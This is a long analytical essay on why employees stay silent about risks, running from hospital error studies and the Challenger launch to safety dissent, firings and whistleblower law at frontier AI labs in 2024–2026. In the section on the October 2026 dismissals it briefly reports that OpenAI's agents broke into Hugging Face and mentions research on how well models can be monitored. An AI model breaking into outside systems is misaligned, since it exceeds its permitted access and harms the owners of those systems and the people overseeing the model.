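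Other evidence suggests that the boss matters. Knoll, Neves and colleagues, in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams in Portugal, using seven-point scales. For each extra point in a team's rating of its manager's openness, silence out of resignation was 0.75 points lower and silence out of fear 0.49 points lower. Teammates also tended to hold similar assumed rules about speaking up, and about 23% of the variation in these rules was between teams. But Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, found no such clustering in four organizations. If Glassenberg is right, people mostly bring their rules with them from families, schools and earlier jobs, and a new manager can't do much to change them. Settling the question would require following people's rules over time, and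 Knoll and colleagues knew of no study that had done so.

### Why better teams can report more errors

Psychological safety is a shared belief among members of a team that they can ask questions, admit mistakes and disagree without humiliation or punishment. Edmondson came to the idea through a hospital study in which she expected well-led nursing units to make fewer drug errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* explains that she compared eight units in two hospitals over six months. Trained investigators identified errors from charts, daily visits and confidential reports. The rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days and, contrary to her expectation, were higher in units whose members rated the nurse manager as a better coach (a correlation of 0.74).

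Edmondson concluded that nurses in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. This would explain why good coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors that came to light only through voluntary reports, but 0.31 with errors that also showed up in the charts, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with eight units. A researcher who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results ranked the units by openness, and his ranking closely matched the error rates. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), a nurse in one of the punitive units recalls being "made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

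If one team makes 20 errors and reports 80% of them, while another makes 40 and reports 10%, the safer team will have 16 reports on file and the more dangerous one will have 4. A director who sees only the reports will praise the more dangerous team.

Many complaints aren't a reliable sign of a healthy workplace either, because the number means little without knowing how many problems people noticed. Edmondson acknowledged that she couldn't separate actual errors from detected ones, and later results are mixed. Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological safety and patient safety*, found only nine studies that compared psychological safety with objective measures of patient safety. Five reported a significant relationship, but in two of these, teams with more psychological safety reported fewer errors. In a radiation oncology department, physicians felt the safest but were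 less likely to use the reporting system than staff who felt less safe.

### The Challenger launch decision

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. Rubber stiffens in the cold, so it fills a gap more slowly.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built Challenger's boosters, objected to the launch the evening before, although people often cite the disaster as a case of silence. They advised NASA by teleconference not to launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. They expected about 29°F in the morning. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist, described the soot that had blown past a ring on the 53-degree flight. NASA managers replied that soot had also got past a ring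 at 75 degrees. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Boisjoly could say only that the cold was "away from goodness" and couldn't put a number on the danger.

Thiokol's staff then left the call to talk among themselves. Jerald Mason, a senior executive, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend launching without asking the engineers to vote. Back on the call, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly later testified that he felt he had done all he could, which suggests he kept quiet more from a sense of futility than from fear. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation and kept objecting. But the officials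 who gave final approval never learned that the engineers had advised against launching.

Normally a contractor had to show that its rocket was ready to fly. Boisjoly testified that this time the engineers had to prove that it wasn't. The difference matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose the data suggest a one-in-ten chance that the seal will fail. Nobody can prove that the launch is safe or that it is unsafe, so it waits under the normal rule and goes ahead under the reversed one.

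The engineers also had a stronger case than they managed to present in one evening. They concentrated on flights with damaged seals, which had occurred in both cool and warm weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident looked at all the flights and found damage on all four with joints at 63°F or colder, but on only three of about twenty warmer flights. If NASA had asked for proof of safety, someone might have looked for that pattern before the launch.

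### How a warning sign became normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that the disaster resulted from years of small decisions, not from NASA's managers knowingly gambling with the crew's lives. Through a process she calls the normalization of deviance, a group comes to accept departures from its own standards. According to the design, hot gas should never have damaged the O-rings, but it did on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Following official procedures, engineers studied the damage, calculated that the ring could lose more material and still seal, and classified the risk as acceptable. When worse damage appeared, they again followed the procedures and compared it with what they had already accepted.

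The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, attacked the reasoning behind these decisions. On one flight, gas had burned a third of the way through the part of the ring that mattered, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the ring wasn't supposed to burn at all. The shuttle had completed its first 24 flights safely, but that didn't prove much either. Even if every flight had a 5% chance of disaster, the shuttle would have had a 29% chance of doing so.

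Vaughan's account doesn't fully explain the engineers who never accepted the damage as normal. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo that a seal failure could kill the crew. In Vaughan's defense, Thiokol kept recommending launches after that memo, with its engineers' involvement, while it looked for a better seal. But on the evening before the launch the engineers objected and their managers overruled them, and a shared culture can't fully explain that disagreement. The commission put more weight on the customer's influence, finding that Thiokol's managers changed their position to accommodate NASA. Another objection is that the operators of every complicated machine tolerate some faults, and it's easy to pick out the fatal one afterward.

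I expect both explanations are partly true of Challenger. Years of accepted damage probably made the engineers' warning look weak, and commercial pressure probably gave their managers a reason to drop it.

### What has reduced deference

The airline industry has tried hardest to change how juniors and superiors talk to each other. In December 1978, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The other crew members mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough to make him land. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. In 1981, United began one of the first courses in what is now called crew resource management. These courses teach juniors to state a concern plainly, propose an action and repeat themselves if the captain doesn't respond. They also teach captains to ask for objections, so that the crew knows the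 rule against correcting the captain no longer applies.

In 2008, Paul O'Connor and colleagues pooled 16 evaluations of such training and found large improvements in attitudes and behavior. They couldn't show that it prevented accidents, which are too rare for most studies to detect a change. Robert Helmreich, who helped develop the training, reported that its effects on attitudes faded without refreshers and that a few pilots rejected it.

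The US Department of Veterans Affairs adapted the aviation training for its operating rooms. In 2010, Julia Neily and colleagues reported that annual surgical mortality had fallen by 18% at 74 trained hospitals, compared with 7% at 34 hospitals still waiting for the training. The hospitals weren't assigned at random, and the program also introduced checklists and briefings, so more outspoken nurses may explain only part of the improvement.

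Confidential reporting programs collect accounts of problems that people would otherwise keep to themselves. In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain, but their company had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year, but pilots didn't trust an agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days.

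The program has received more than two million reports, so a trusted intermediary does get people to disclose things. The program's effect on accidents is harder to establish, because aircraft, navigation and training all improved over the same decades. Pilots also often report mistakes that are already over. A report that takes weeks to process wouldn't have stopped a launch the next morning.

### How silence misleads colleagues

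Employees sometimes keep quiet even when they know their colleagues share their concern. Of the 34 people in the 2003 interviews who had kept a concern to themselves, 26 said their colleagues knew about the problem and also felt unable to raise it. Morrison and Milliken, in *Sounds of Silence*, compare this to an office where everyone whispers that the chief executive has no clothes on, and only the chief executive doesn't know.

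But the whispering doesn't reach everybody, and as in the spiral of silence, people who hear no objections assume there are none. Even the whisperers can lose track of what the others think. Suppose six testers agree over lunch that a model needs more work, but say nothing at the launch meeting. At the next meeting, the director says the testing team fully supports the launch. The director might know more than they do, so each tester may start to wonder whether the others changed their minds. Silence can therefore produce pluralistic ignorance even in a group whose members once knew what the others thought.

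Knoll and colleagues suggest why the silence might then last. A team may at first discuss whether it is safe to challenge the manager, but once its members settle on keeping quiet, the discussion stops. Newcomers then pick up the habit without learning the reason, and may keep it after the manager who caused it has left.

### The prediction for a lab

If these explanations are right, employees at a frontier AI lab will most often keep concerns to themselves when one manager controls both the release date and their career prospects. A director who has promised a February launch is hard to persuade, so objecting looks futile. If the same director decides on promotions in March, objecting also looks risky. The assumed rules against embarrassing or bypassing a boss apply to this director too. Employees could therefore stay silent even if the director is kind, has never punished anyone and wants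 to hear their concerns. Punishment, including dismissals and restrictive contracts, would make them even less likely to speak up.

Employees may keep concerns to themselves even when their immediate supervisor is friendly. Psych Safety's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* describes 89 interviews at a large technology company in which employees partly attributed their reluctance to speak up to leaders two to five levels above them. At an AI lab, leaders at those levels may set the launch date.

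A lab could test the prediction by having testers record their concerns each week with an outside researcher, who would later check how many had reached the launch review. Counting complaints wouldn't work, for the reason the hospital study showed. The share of concerns that never reached the review should be larger where testers report to the head of the launch than where they report to someone with no stake in the launch date. These teams may also differ in how rushed they are, so the best comparison would be the same team before and after a change in who it reports to. If the share stayed the same, the prediction would be wrong.

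The lab could learn why people didn't raise concerns by trying different remedies on different teams. A confidential channel should help most if people are afraid, and a written reply to every concern should help most if they think objecting is futile. If they assume there are unspoken rules against objecting, the director could ask each tester in turn for the strongest reason to delay before sharing his or her own opinion, so that staying silent would break the rules.

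None of these remedies would have been enough for the testers who told OpenAI in April 2025 that its GPT-4o update felt slightly off. They spoke up, but like Boisjoly they had only an impression to weigh against favorable numbers. If the launch review had required evidence of safety, their unease would have been a reason to run more tests.

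## Whether frontier labs punish safety dissent

OpenAI overruled the testers who felt uneasy about its GPT-4o update, but no public account suggests that it punished them. Overruling dissent is different from suppressing it, and a lab could not release anything if every objector had a veto.

### What would count as suppression

A lab can suppress dissent with a contract clause that forbids employees to criticize the lab or reveal what they know. Anyone who can obtain the contract can check for such a clause.

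A company can also retaliate, which means penalizing an employee because she objected. Retaliation is harder to prove because it depends on the company's motive, and the company can nearly always point to something else she did.

Exclusion is harder for outsiders to see than dismissal. Suppose a researcher questions a test result in March, and in April her manager stops inviting her to launch meetings. She keeps her job, pay and shares, so no public record shows the change.

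Employees can also be afraid when the lab has done none of these things. They may have heard a rumor, or they may be following the unspoken rules about bosses that Detert and Edmondson found. Fear alone doesn't show that the lab did anything wrong, but it still keeps outsiders from hearing the concern.

### The 2024 exit agreements

OpenAI's exit agreements are the clearest known case of a frontier lab using contracts to silence criticism. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing employees had to promise never to criticize the company and never to disclose that promise. Those who refused, as Daniel Kokotajlo did, could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take back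 vested shares. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and released most of them from the promise.

If Altman was right that OpenAI never took back any shares, a count of punished critics would have stayed at zero while the agreements were in force, even though the threat could still have kept people quiet. Signers also couldn't mention the agreement, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a silent former employee had no complaints or was barred from voicing them.

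That June, thirteen current and former lab employees called for a "right to warn." They asked the companies to drop these clauses, set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, tolerate open criticism, and not retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signers complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and the risks they feared weren't illegal yet. OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

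In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements, like OpenAI's, had contained non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them.

### Disputed firings and limits on publishing

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. He had also sent board members a memo criticizing the company's security, and by his account, OpenAI told him the memo was why he was fired rather than warned. *OpenAI #8*, a post by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that if this is true, OpenAI retaliated against a whistleblower. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

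Sayidali et al. describe another disputed case. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali et al. point out that almost nobody could prove the firing was retaliation, and that her former colleagues know this.

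Other complaints concern exclusion and control over publishing. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI, left in May 2024 and said that safety culture had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research about the risks of advanced AI. In late 2025, the economist Tom Cunningham told colleagues in a farewell message that his research team was turning into an advocacy arm for the company. Windows Central, citing WIRED, reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, rejected the criticism in an internal memo.

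These complaints come from people who left, and those who stayed may have seen things differently. A company also has some right to decide what it publishes under its own name. But several people in different jobs described the same narrowing over about two years, and their accounts are harder to dismiss than a complaint from one unhappy former employee.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni studied "monitorability", or how well people can check what a model is doing, for example by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Both had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

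The three researchers OpenAI fired had all recently criticized AI development in public, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). On September 10, Balesni wrote that there was more than a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone. The next day, Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang responded to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic by warning about the speed of work on self-improving AI. None of the reporting that Tech Times UK reviewed linked these posts to the dismissals.

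OpenAI first said that the three researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On October 9, after the three had published a letter, the company said that its investigation had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond anything described in the letter, according to The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026). It said that it does not fire people for raising concerns and regards critical debate about safety as essential. The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", it said in a statement quoted in Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several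 violations.

OpenAI may have good reasons for giving so little detail. It may want to protect its former employees' privacy, or its lawyers may have advised it to say nothing more. Describing the information could also reveal it. A lab that trains very capable models has safety reasons as well as commercial ones to guard its secrets, since a rival or a criminal could use them. A strict rule on sensitive information therefore isn't evidence of hostility to safety work.

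### What each researcher answered

Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They deny having engaged with outsiders beyond what their jobs called for. But they report being accused of different things, so their answers should be considered separately.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the evaluator the company had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI's head of safety called him to a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then walked him out. By his account, OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. In the letter, the three argue that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was writing its internal policies as it went along, and that Korbak tried to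 follow the policies in place at the time.

Balesni was trying to get several AI companies to agree not to build models that people can't monitor, which would have been hard to do without talking to people outside OpenAI. According to the letter, he discussed the work with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

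Wang says her case involved access to an executive's email, not an outside organization. OpenAI had given her the access so that she could help with recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but IT didn't, and the executive's messages kept arriving in her inbox mixed with her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to end the access.

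They also deny a rumor that they gave The Information, a technology news site, the material for a September 1 article about OpenAI models that might be harder to monitor, and point out that the article damaged their negotiations with other companies. They had also heard talk of a shared board-level memo, but write that OpenAI never raised this with them.

Each of these replies is plausible, and Wang's should be the easiest to check. If she filed a request to remove the access, the IT department will have a dated record of it. But the three replied only to the accusations they knew about, and OpenAI has said it found more.

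### The dispute over METR

Korbak says OpenAI fired him over METR. OpenAI has not linked the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. The *Journal* reported that the case involved confidential information allegedly shared with an outside organization that evaluates AI models. That fits Korbak's account, though OpenAI did not name the organization.

The two sides' accounts may be compatible. Suppose, though nobody has reported this, that OpenAI allowed Korbak to discuss the break-in with METR, and he also sent METR a document about an unreleased model, without permission, because it helped explain what the agents had done. Korbak could truthfully say he was fired for talking to METR, which was his job, and OpenAI could truthfully say it fired him for sharing the document. The dispute therefore depends on what Korbak sent and what the rules allowed at the time.

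Such disputes are likely when a company works with an outside evaluator. The evaluator needs more than pre-approved information to do useful work, so an employee has to decide, often quickly, how much to share. If the company can fire that employee for breaking unwritten rules, the next person in the role will share less. METR would then know less about the models it evaluates, even if OpenAI never told anyone to withhold information.

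The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR or to limit what outside auditors could see. OpenAI said on October 9 that it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors. That is some evidence against their fear, although the contracts could still limit what assessors see.

### Was disagreement normal, and did the firings chill it?

Korbak and colleagues write that, until the firings, OpenAI employees could disagree openly about safety and the company encouraged them to consult independent organizations. They also write that the firings, and how the company communicated about them, have made former colleagues afraid.

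The first claim has good support from the weeks before the firings. Korbak publicly thanked his employer for letting him criticize it, and according to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the Pacing the Frontier petition. But Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and Cunningham had described a less tolerant company. On the day the letter came out, Wang also wrote that the three "were not the first to be pushed out" in suspicious circumstances, which is hard to reconcile with a long tradition of openness. Perhaps safety researchers had more freedom than other staff, or OpenAI had become more open by 2026. The three also have an interest in describing the old culture as permissive, because the more normal their conduct was, the harder it is for OpenAI to justify firing them for it.

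The evidence for the second claim is weaker. The letter contains no example of an employee who stayed silent because of the dismissals, and its writers had already left, so they must have relied on what former colleagues told them. OpenAI has published nothing that would confirm or refute the claim. Still, the reasoning is sound. If people don't know which conduct led to the firings, they will avoid anything that might have.

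Suppose an engineer wants to send METR a log file that she thinks would help an investigation. She values sending it at 20 points and losing her job at minus 200. In September, she thinks there is a 2% chance that OpenAI would fire her for it, an expected loss of 4 points, so she would send it. After the dismissals, she thinks the chance is 15%, an expected loss of 30 points, so she wouldn't. Her estimate could be far too high, and OpenAI might have welcomed her sending the file.

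OpenAI's statement that it never fires people for raising concerns doesn't help this engineer much, because she can't tell whether sending a log file counts as raising a concern or as mishandling information. A written rule would help her. Korbak and colleagues asked for one in their letter, and OpenAI could publish one without revealing anything about why it fired them.

### California's law

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from gagging or punishing covered safety staff who report through official routes. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that the developer must update the person who made the report every month. It must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter,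 excluding any who are accused in the report. This could help employees who think speaking up is futile, since the developer has to reply to them.

If a covered employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. An employee who wins can recover attorney's fees. These rules matter because the company usually holds most of the evidence.

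The law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage may be less restrictive than it looks. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the act also requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and bars large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks. Employees can report a breach of these duties without showing that it endangered anyone. For example, the law could protect a tester who reported that her company had hidden an incident, even if the incident hurt nobody. But the legislature weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

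Senate Bill 53 would probably not protect what Korbak says he did. METR is not a government authority or a manager at OpenAI, and talking to it as part of an assigned job isn't the same as reporting a danger. A contract that bars employees from talking to evaluators or newspapers also seems lawful under the act, as long as it still lets them report through official channels. So OpenAI could have treated the three unfairly without breaking the law.

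### Federal bills and European rules

No federal law protects AI employees who warn of dangers that aren't illegal. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover employees who reasonably believe there is a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. A researcher who thought a model might help someone poison a dozen people would be much more likely to be protected under this standard than under California's. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, with contractors included, as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

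Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal so far. They praise it for protecting reports made inside and outside the company, and for barring contracts that force employees to take future disputes to private arbitration, where the public can't follow them. They think it and the other federal proposals still leave gaps that Congress should close. All three write as advocates for whistleblowers.

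The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, includes whistleblower provisions but would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If it overrode California's whistleblower protections, employees' protection would depend on how well Congress had written the replacement. Binding safeguards have made slow progress. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

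The European Union goes further on who may report and to whom. A 2019 directive protects people who learn of certain breaches of EU law through their work, including contractors and former employees. The employer must prove that any penalty had another cause. The directive also protects people who go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, usually within three months, or if the danger is imminent. From August 2026 it also covers breaches of the EU's AI Act, and the European AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. But the directive doesn't cover dangers that involve no breach of law, and it may do little for a researcher in San Francisco, who would need protection from an American employer under American law.

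Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where British law protects workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety, as long as they reasonably believe that the danger exists and that reporting it is in the public interest. They don't have to show that anyone broke a law, but the conditions are stricter if they go to the press.

### The labs' own policies

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. In its safety policy from the same month, Anthropic promised a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously and ruled out non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

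The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven AI companies in its July 2025 AI Safety Index and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. The institute was right to count this in OpenAI's favor, because publishing a policy lets employees and outsiders check what the company has promised. But OpenAI is also the lab with the most publicly disputed firings of safety staff, so a good transparency rating doesn't show how a lab treats people who use its policy. California has since required large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, so the labs now differ in whether employees trust the channel and whether anyone acts on the reports.

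There appears to be no public survey that asks random samples of staff at several frontier labs whether they feel able to raise safety concerns. Without one, nobody can say whether fear of speaking up is more common at OpenAI than at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. OpenAI may appear most often in these stories because it treats dissenters worse, or because its dissenters are more willing to talk.

### What dissent and dismissals can prove

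A lab with a few hundred public critics may still suppress dissent. The people who sign petitions are those who have the least to lose by signing, and the criticism a company tolerates may be the kind that harms it least. Balesni could post that AI might kill everyone, which newspapers had been printing for years. An employee who posted the results of one failed safety test would be telling the public something new and might be breaking her contract. Visible dissent is good evidence that OpenAI didn't punish every critic, but it reveals little about what happened to specific, damaging information.

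A dismissal isn't proof of suppression either, since safety researchers can mishandle information like anyone else. If a company with 400 open critics fires 1% of its staff for misconduct each year, it will fire about four critics a year without retaliating against anybody. Three critics who work on related subjects are unlikely to be fired in the same week by coincidence, but a single investigation could explain it. The Information's article might have led OpenAI to examine what everyone working on monitorability had shared, though OpenAI hasn't said how its investigation began.

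A vague explanation from the company is also weak evidence of retaliation. Suppose one in five dismissals of outspoken critics is retaliatory. A company that is retaliating might give a vague reason 90% of the time, because it has nothing better to offer, and a company with a legitimate reason might do so 70% of the time, on legal advice. A vague reason would then raise the probability of retaliation from 20% to only about 24%.

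### Records that would settle the question

OpenAI has not made public what information the three mishandled, who received it, which rules they broke, or what its investigators found beyond the conduct described in the letter. An independent reviewer could read these records in confidence and publish only a conclusion. The most useful would be:

- the rules on sharing information with METR and other outsiders, with the date of each change
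- the messages and documents that Korbak and Balesni sent, and any approval from their managers
- Wang's requests to IT and the log of which emails she opened
- the date the investigation began, and what prompted it
- what OpenAI did about other employees who had broken the same rules

If OpenAI began investigating all three before September 10, their public posts that month can't have prompted the investigation, though the posts could still have influenced the decision to fire them. If the investigation began later, the date alone wouldn't show whether the posts prompted it.

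How OpenAI treated other employees matters most, because a company can retaliate by enforcing a genuine rule selectively. Suppose ten people had sent documents to outside researchers without permission. If OpenAI fired all ten, or only those who had sent the most sensitive documents, its explanation would be credible. If it fired the three critics and only gave the other seven a reminder for the same conduct, the rule would look like a pretext, even if the three had broken it. METR could help by describing what it received and saying whether it thought any of it was improper, if its agreement with OpenAI allows that.

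None of these records would show whether the firings frightened the employees who stayed. To find out, someone would have to ask them in confidence which safety concerns they had noticed since October and which they had raised, then compare their responses with any answers OpenAI collected before the firings.

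## What happened when lab employees stated their fears in public

Without a confidential survey, the best evidence of what lab employees think is what they have said publicly. Many spoke up in 2026, in a joint statement in July and after a researcher's resignation in September. If employees had been hiding their views or misjudging what their colleagues thought, hearing from so many others should have changed how people talked, and perhaps how the labs behaved. But if competition between the labs determines how fast they work, everyone could speak freely and the work could continue much as before.

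### The July request

Employees of AI companies published a short statement on July 28 with 1,134 signatures, and its website, Pacing the Frontier (2026), later listed 1,171. The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical tools and governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

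In *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, Stan (2026) explains that the signers wanted a slowdown to be possible if it became necessary, though they weren't asking for one yet. They didn't specify the tools, but one might be a way to check that a rival had stopped a training run.

Signing the statement was hardly an act of rebellion at Anthropic or OpenAI, because both companies endorsed it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

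Some critics thought the statement was too timid. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI. Soares called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" and said that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, someone would close the bridge. He wanted the signers to ask for an option to stop. Mowshowitz preferred Soares's version but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. A reader of the post objected that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, whereas this one tried to change government policy.

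The cautious wording also attracted signers who disagree, as The Decoder noted. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI signer, Vie McCoy, was "not in favor of stopping". The number of signatures therefore measures support for preparing for a slowdown, not support for a slowdown itself.

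### Who signed and who withheld their names

Mowshowitz reproduces figures from the researcher Andrew Trask, who compared each company's number of signers on the first evening with its LinkedIn headcount. The table's last column comes from counting entries in a slightly earlier copy of the list, which the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier*.

| Company | Signers | Share of staff | Signers who withheld their names |
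|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | about 24% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | about 18% |
| Google | 199 | 1.9% | about 35% |

These shares are rough. LinkedIn headcounts depend on people keeping their profiles up to date. Trask also compared all the signers who listed Google as their employer with the staff of Google DeepMind alone, though at least one of those signers works for Google Cloud.

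We can't conclude that the 90% of Anthropic's staff who didn't sign the statement disagreed with it. Some may not have seen it in time, thought it too weak, or been afraid to sign. We also can't conclude that Anthropic's staff are three times as worried as OpenAI's. Suppose half the staff at each company are worried. If a fifth of the worried people sign at one company and a fifteenth at the other, 10% of staff will sign at the first and 3.3% at the second. Active organizers or a sympathetic chief executive at one company could produce that difference.

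But the companies may well differ in what their staff believe, since people who fear AI are more likely to apply to a lab known for worrying about it. The signers were also unusually senior. Mowshowitz notes that far more than 4% of the best-known people at the three companies signed, and thinks the organizers concentrated on them. Speaking out is usually safer for senior people, and these signers had less to fear than usual because their employers supported the statement.

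In akrolsmir's copy, 267 of the 1,134 signers withheld their names. The share was highest at Google, which was not one of the two companies that endorsed the statement. We would expect this if people feared their employer's reaction. But that fear can't be the whole explanation, because a larger share withheld their names at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed, than at OpenAI. Some people may not want strangers to find them online. The list also leaves out anyone too frightened to sign even anonymously.

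### John Schulman's reason for signing

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted the labs to start designing these mechanisms themselves, before the government got involved.

Employees had tried something similar in February, when the Pentagon was pressing Google and OpenAI to accept military uses of AI that Anthropic had refused. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quotes a letter in which employees of both companies accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others ..." they wrote.

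Whether common knowledge can slow a race depends on what the racers want. Axios described the labs as in a prisoner's dilemma. Maya, the engineer competing with Tom for a bonus, was in one too, and knowing that Tom also wanted to go home didn't help her. But suppose two labs would each get 8 points if both slowed down and 2 if both raced. If only one raced, it would get 6 and the other would get nothing. Each lab would then do better to slow down if it thought the other was more than 50% likely to do the same. Economists call this an assurance game. Seeing a rival's chief scientist on a public list might be enough to raise a lab's estimate above 50%.

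If racing alone were worth 10 points instead of 6, each lab would race whatever it expected the other to do, and the list would not change either lab's choice. Leaders who truly expect a race to end in disaster should see themselves in the first game, where racing alone is worth 6, because winning is worth little to them if everyone dies. Those who mainly see a market to win are in the second game.

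There is some evidence that people had underestimated support for slowing down. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now forecasts AI's future, became more optimistic about humanity choosing a careful path, largely because of the statement. Mowshowitz also found the support stronger than he had thought. But both work outside the labs, and pluralistic ignorance requires employees to misjudge each other's views. None of the signers Mowshowitz quotes describes having done so. They write mostly about the danger and competition between companies and countries.

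### Coxon's resignation and the replies

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a model. In posts on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon considered the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake.

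He also wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. He alleged that many executives and senior researchers express this fear in private but tone it down for the press.

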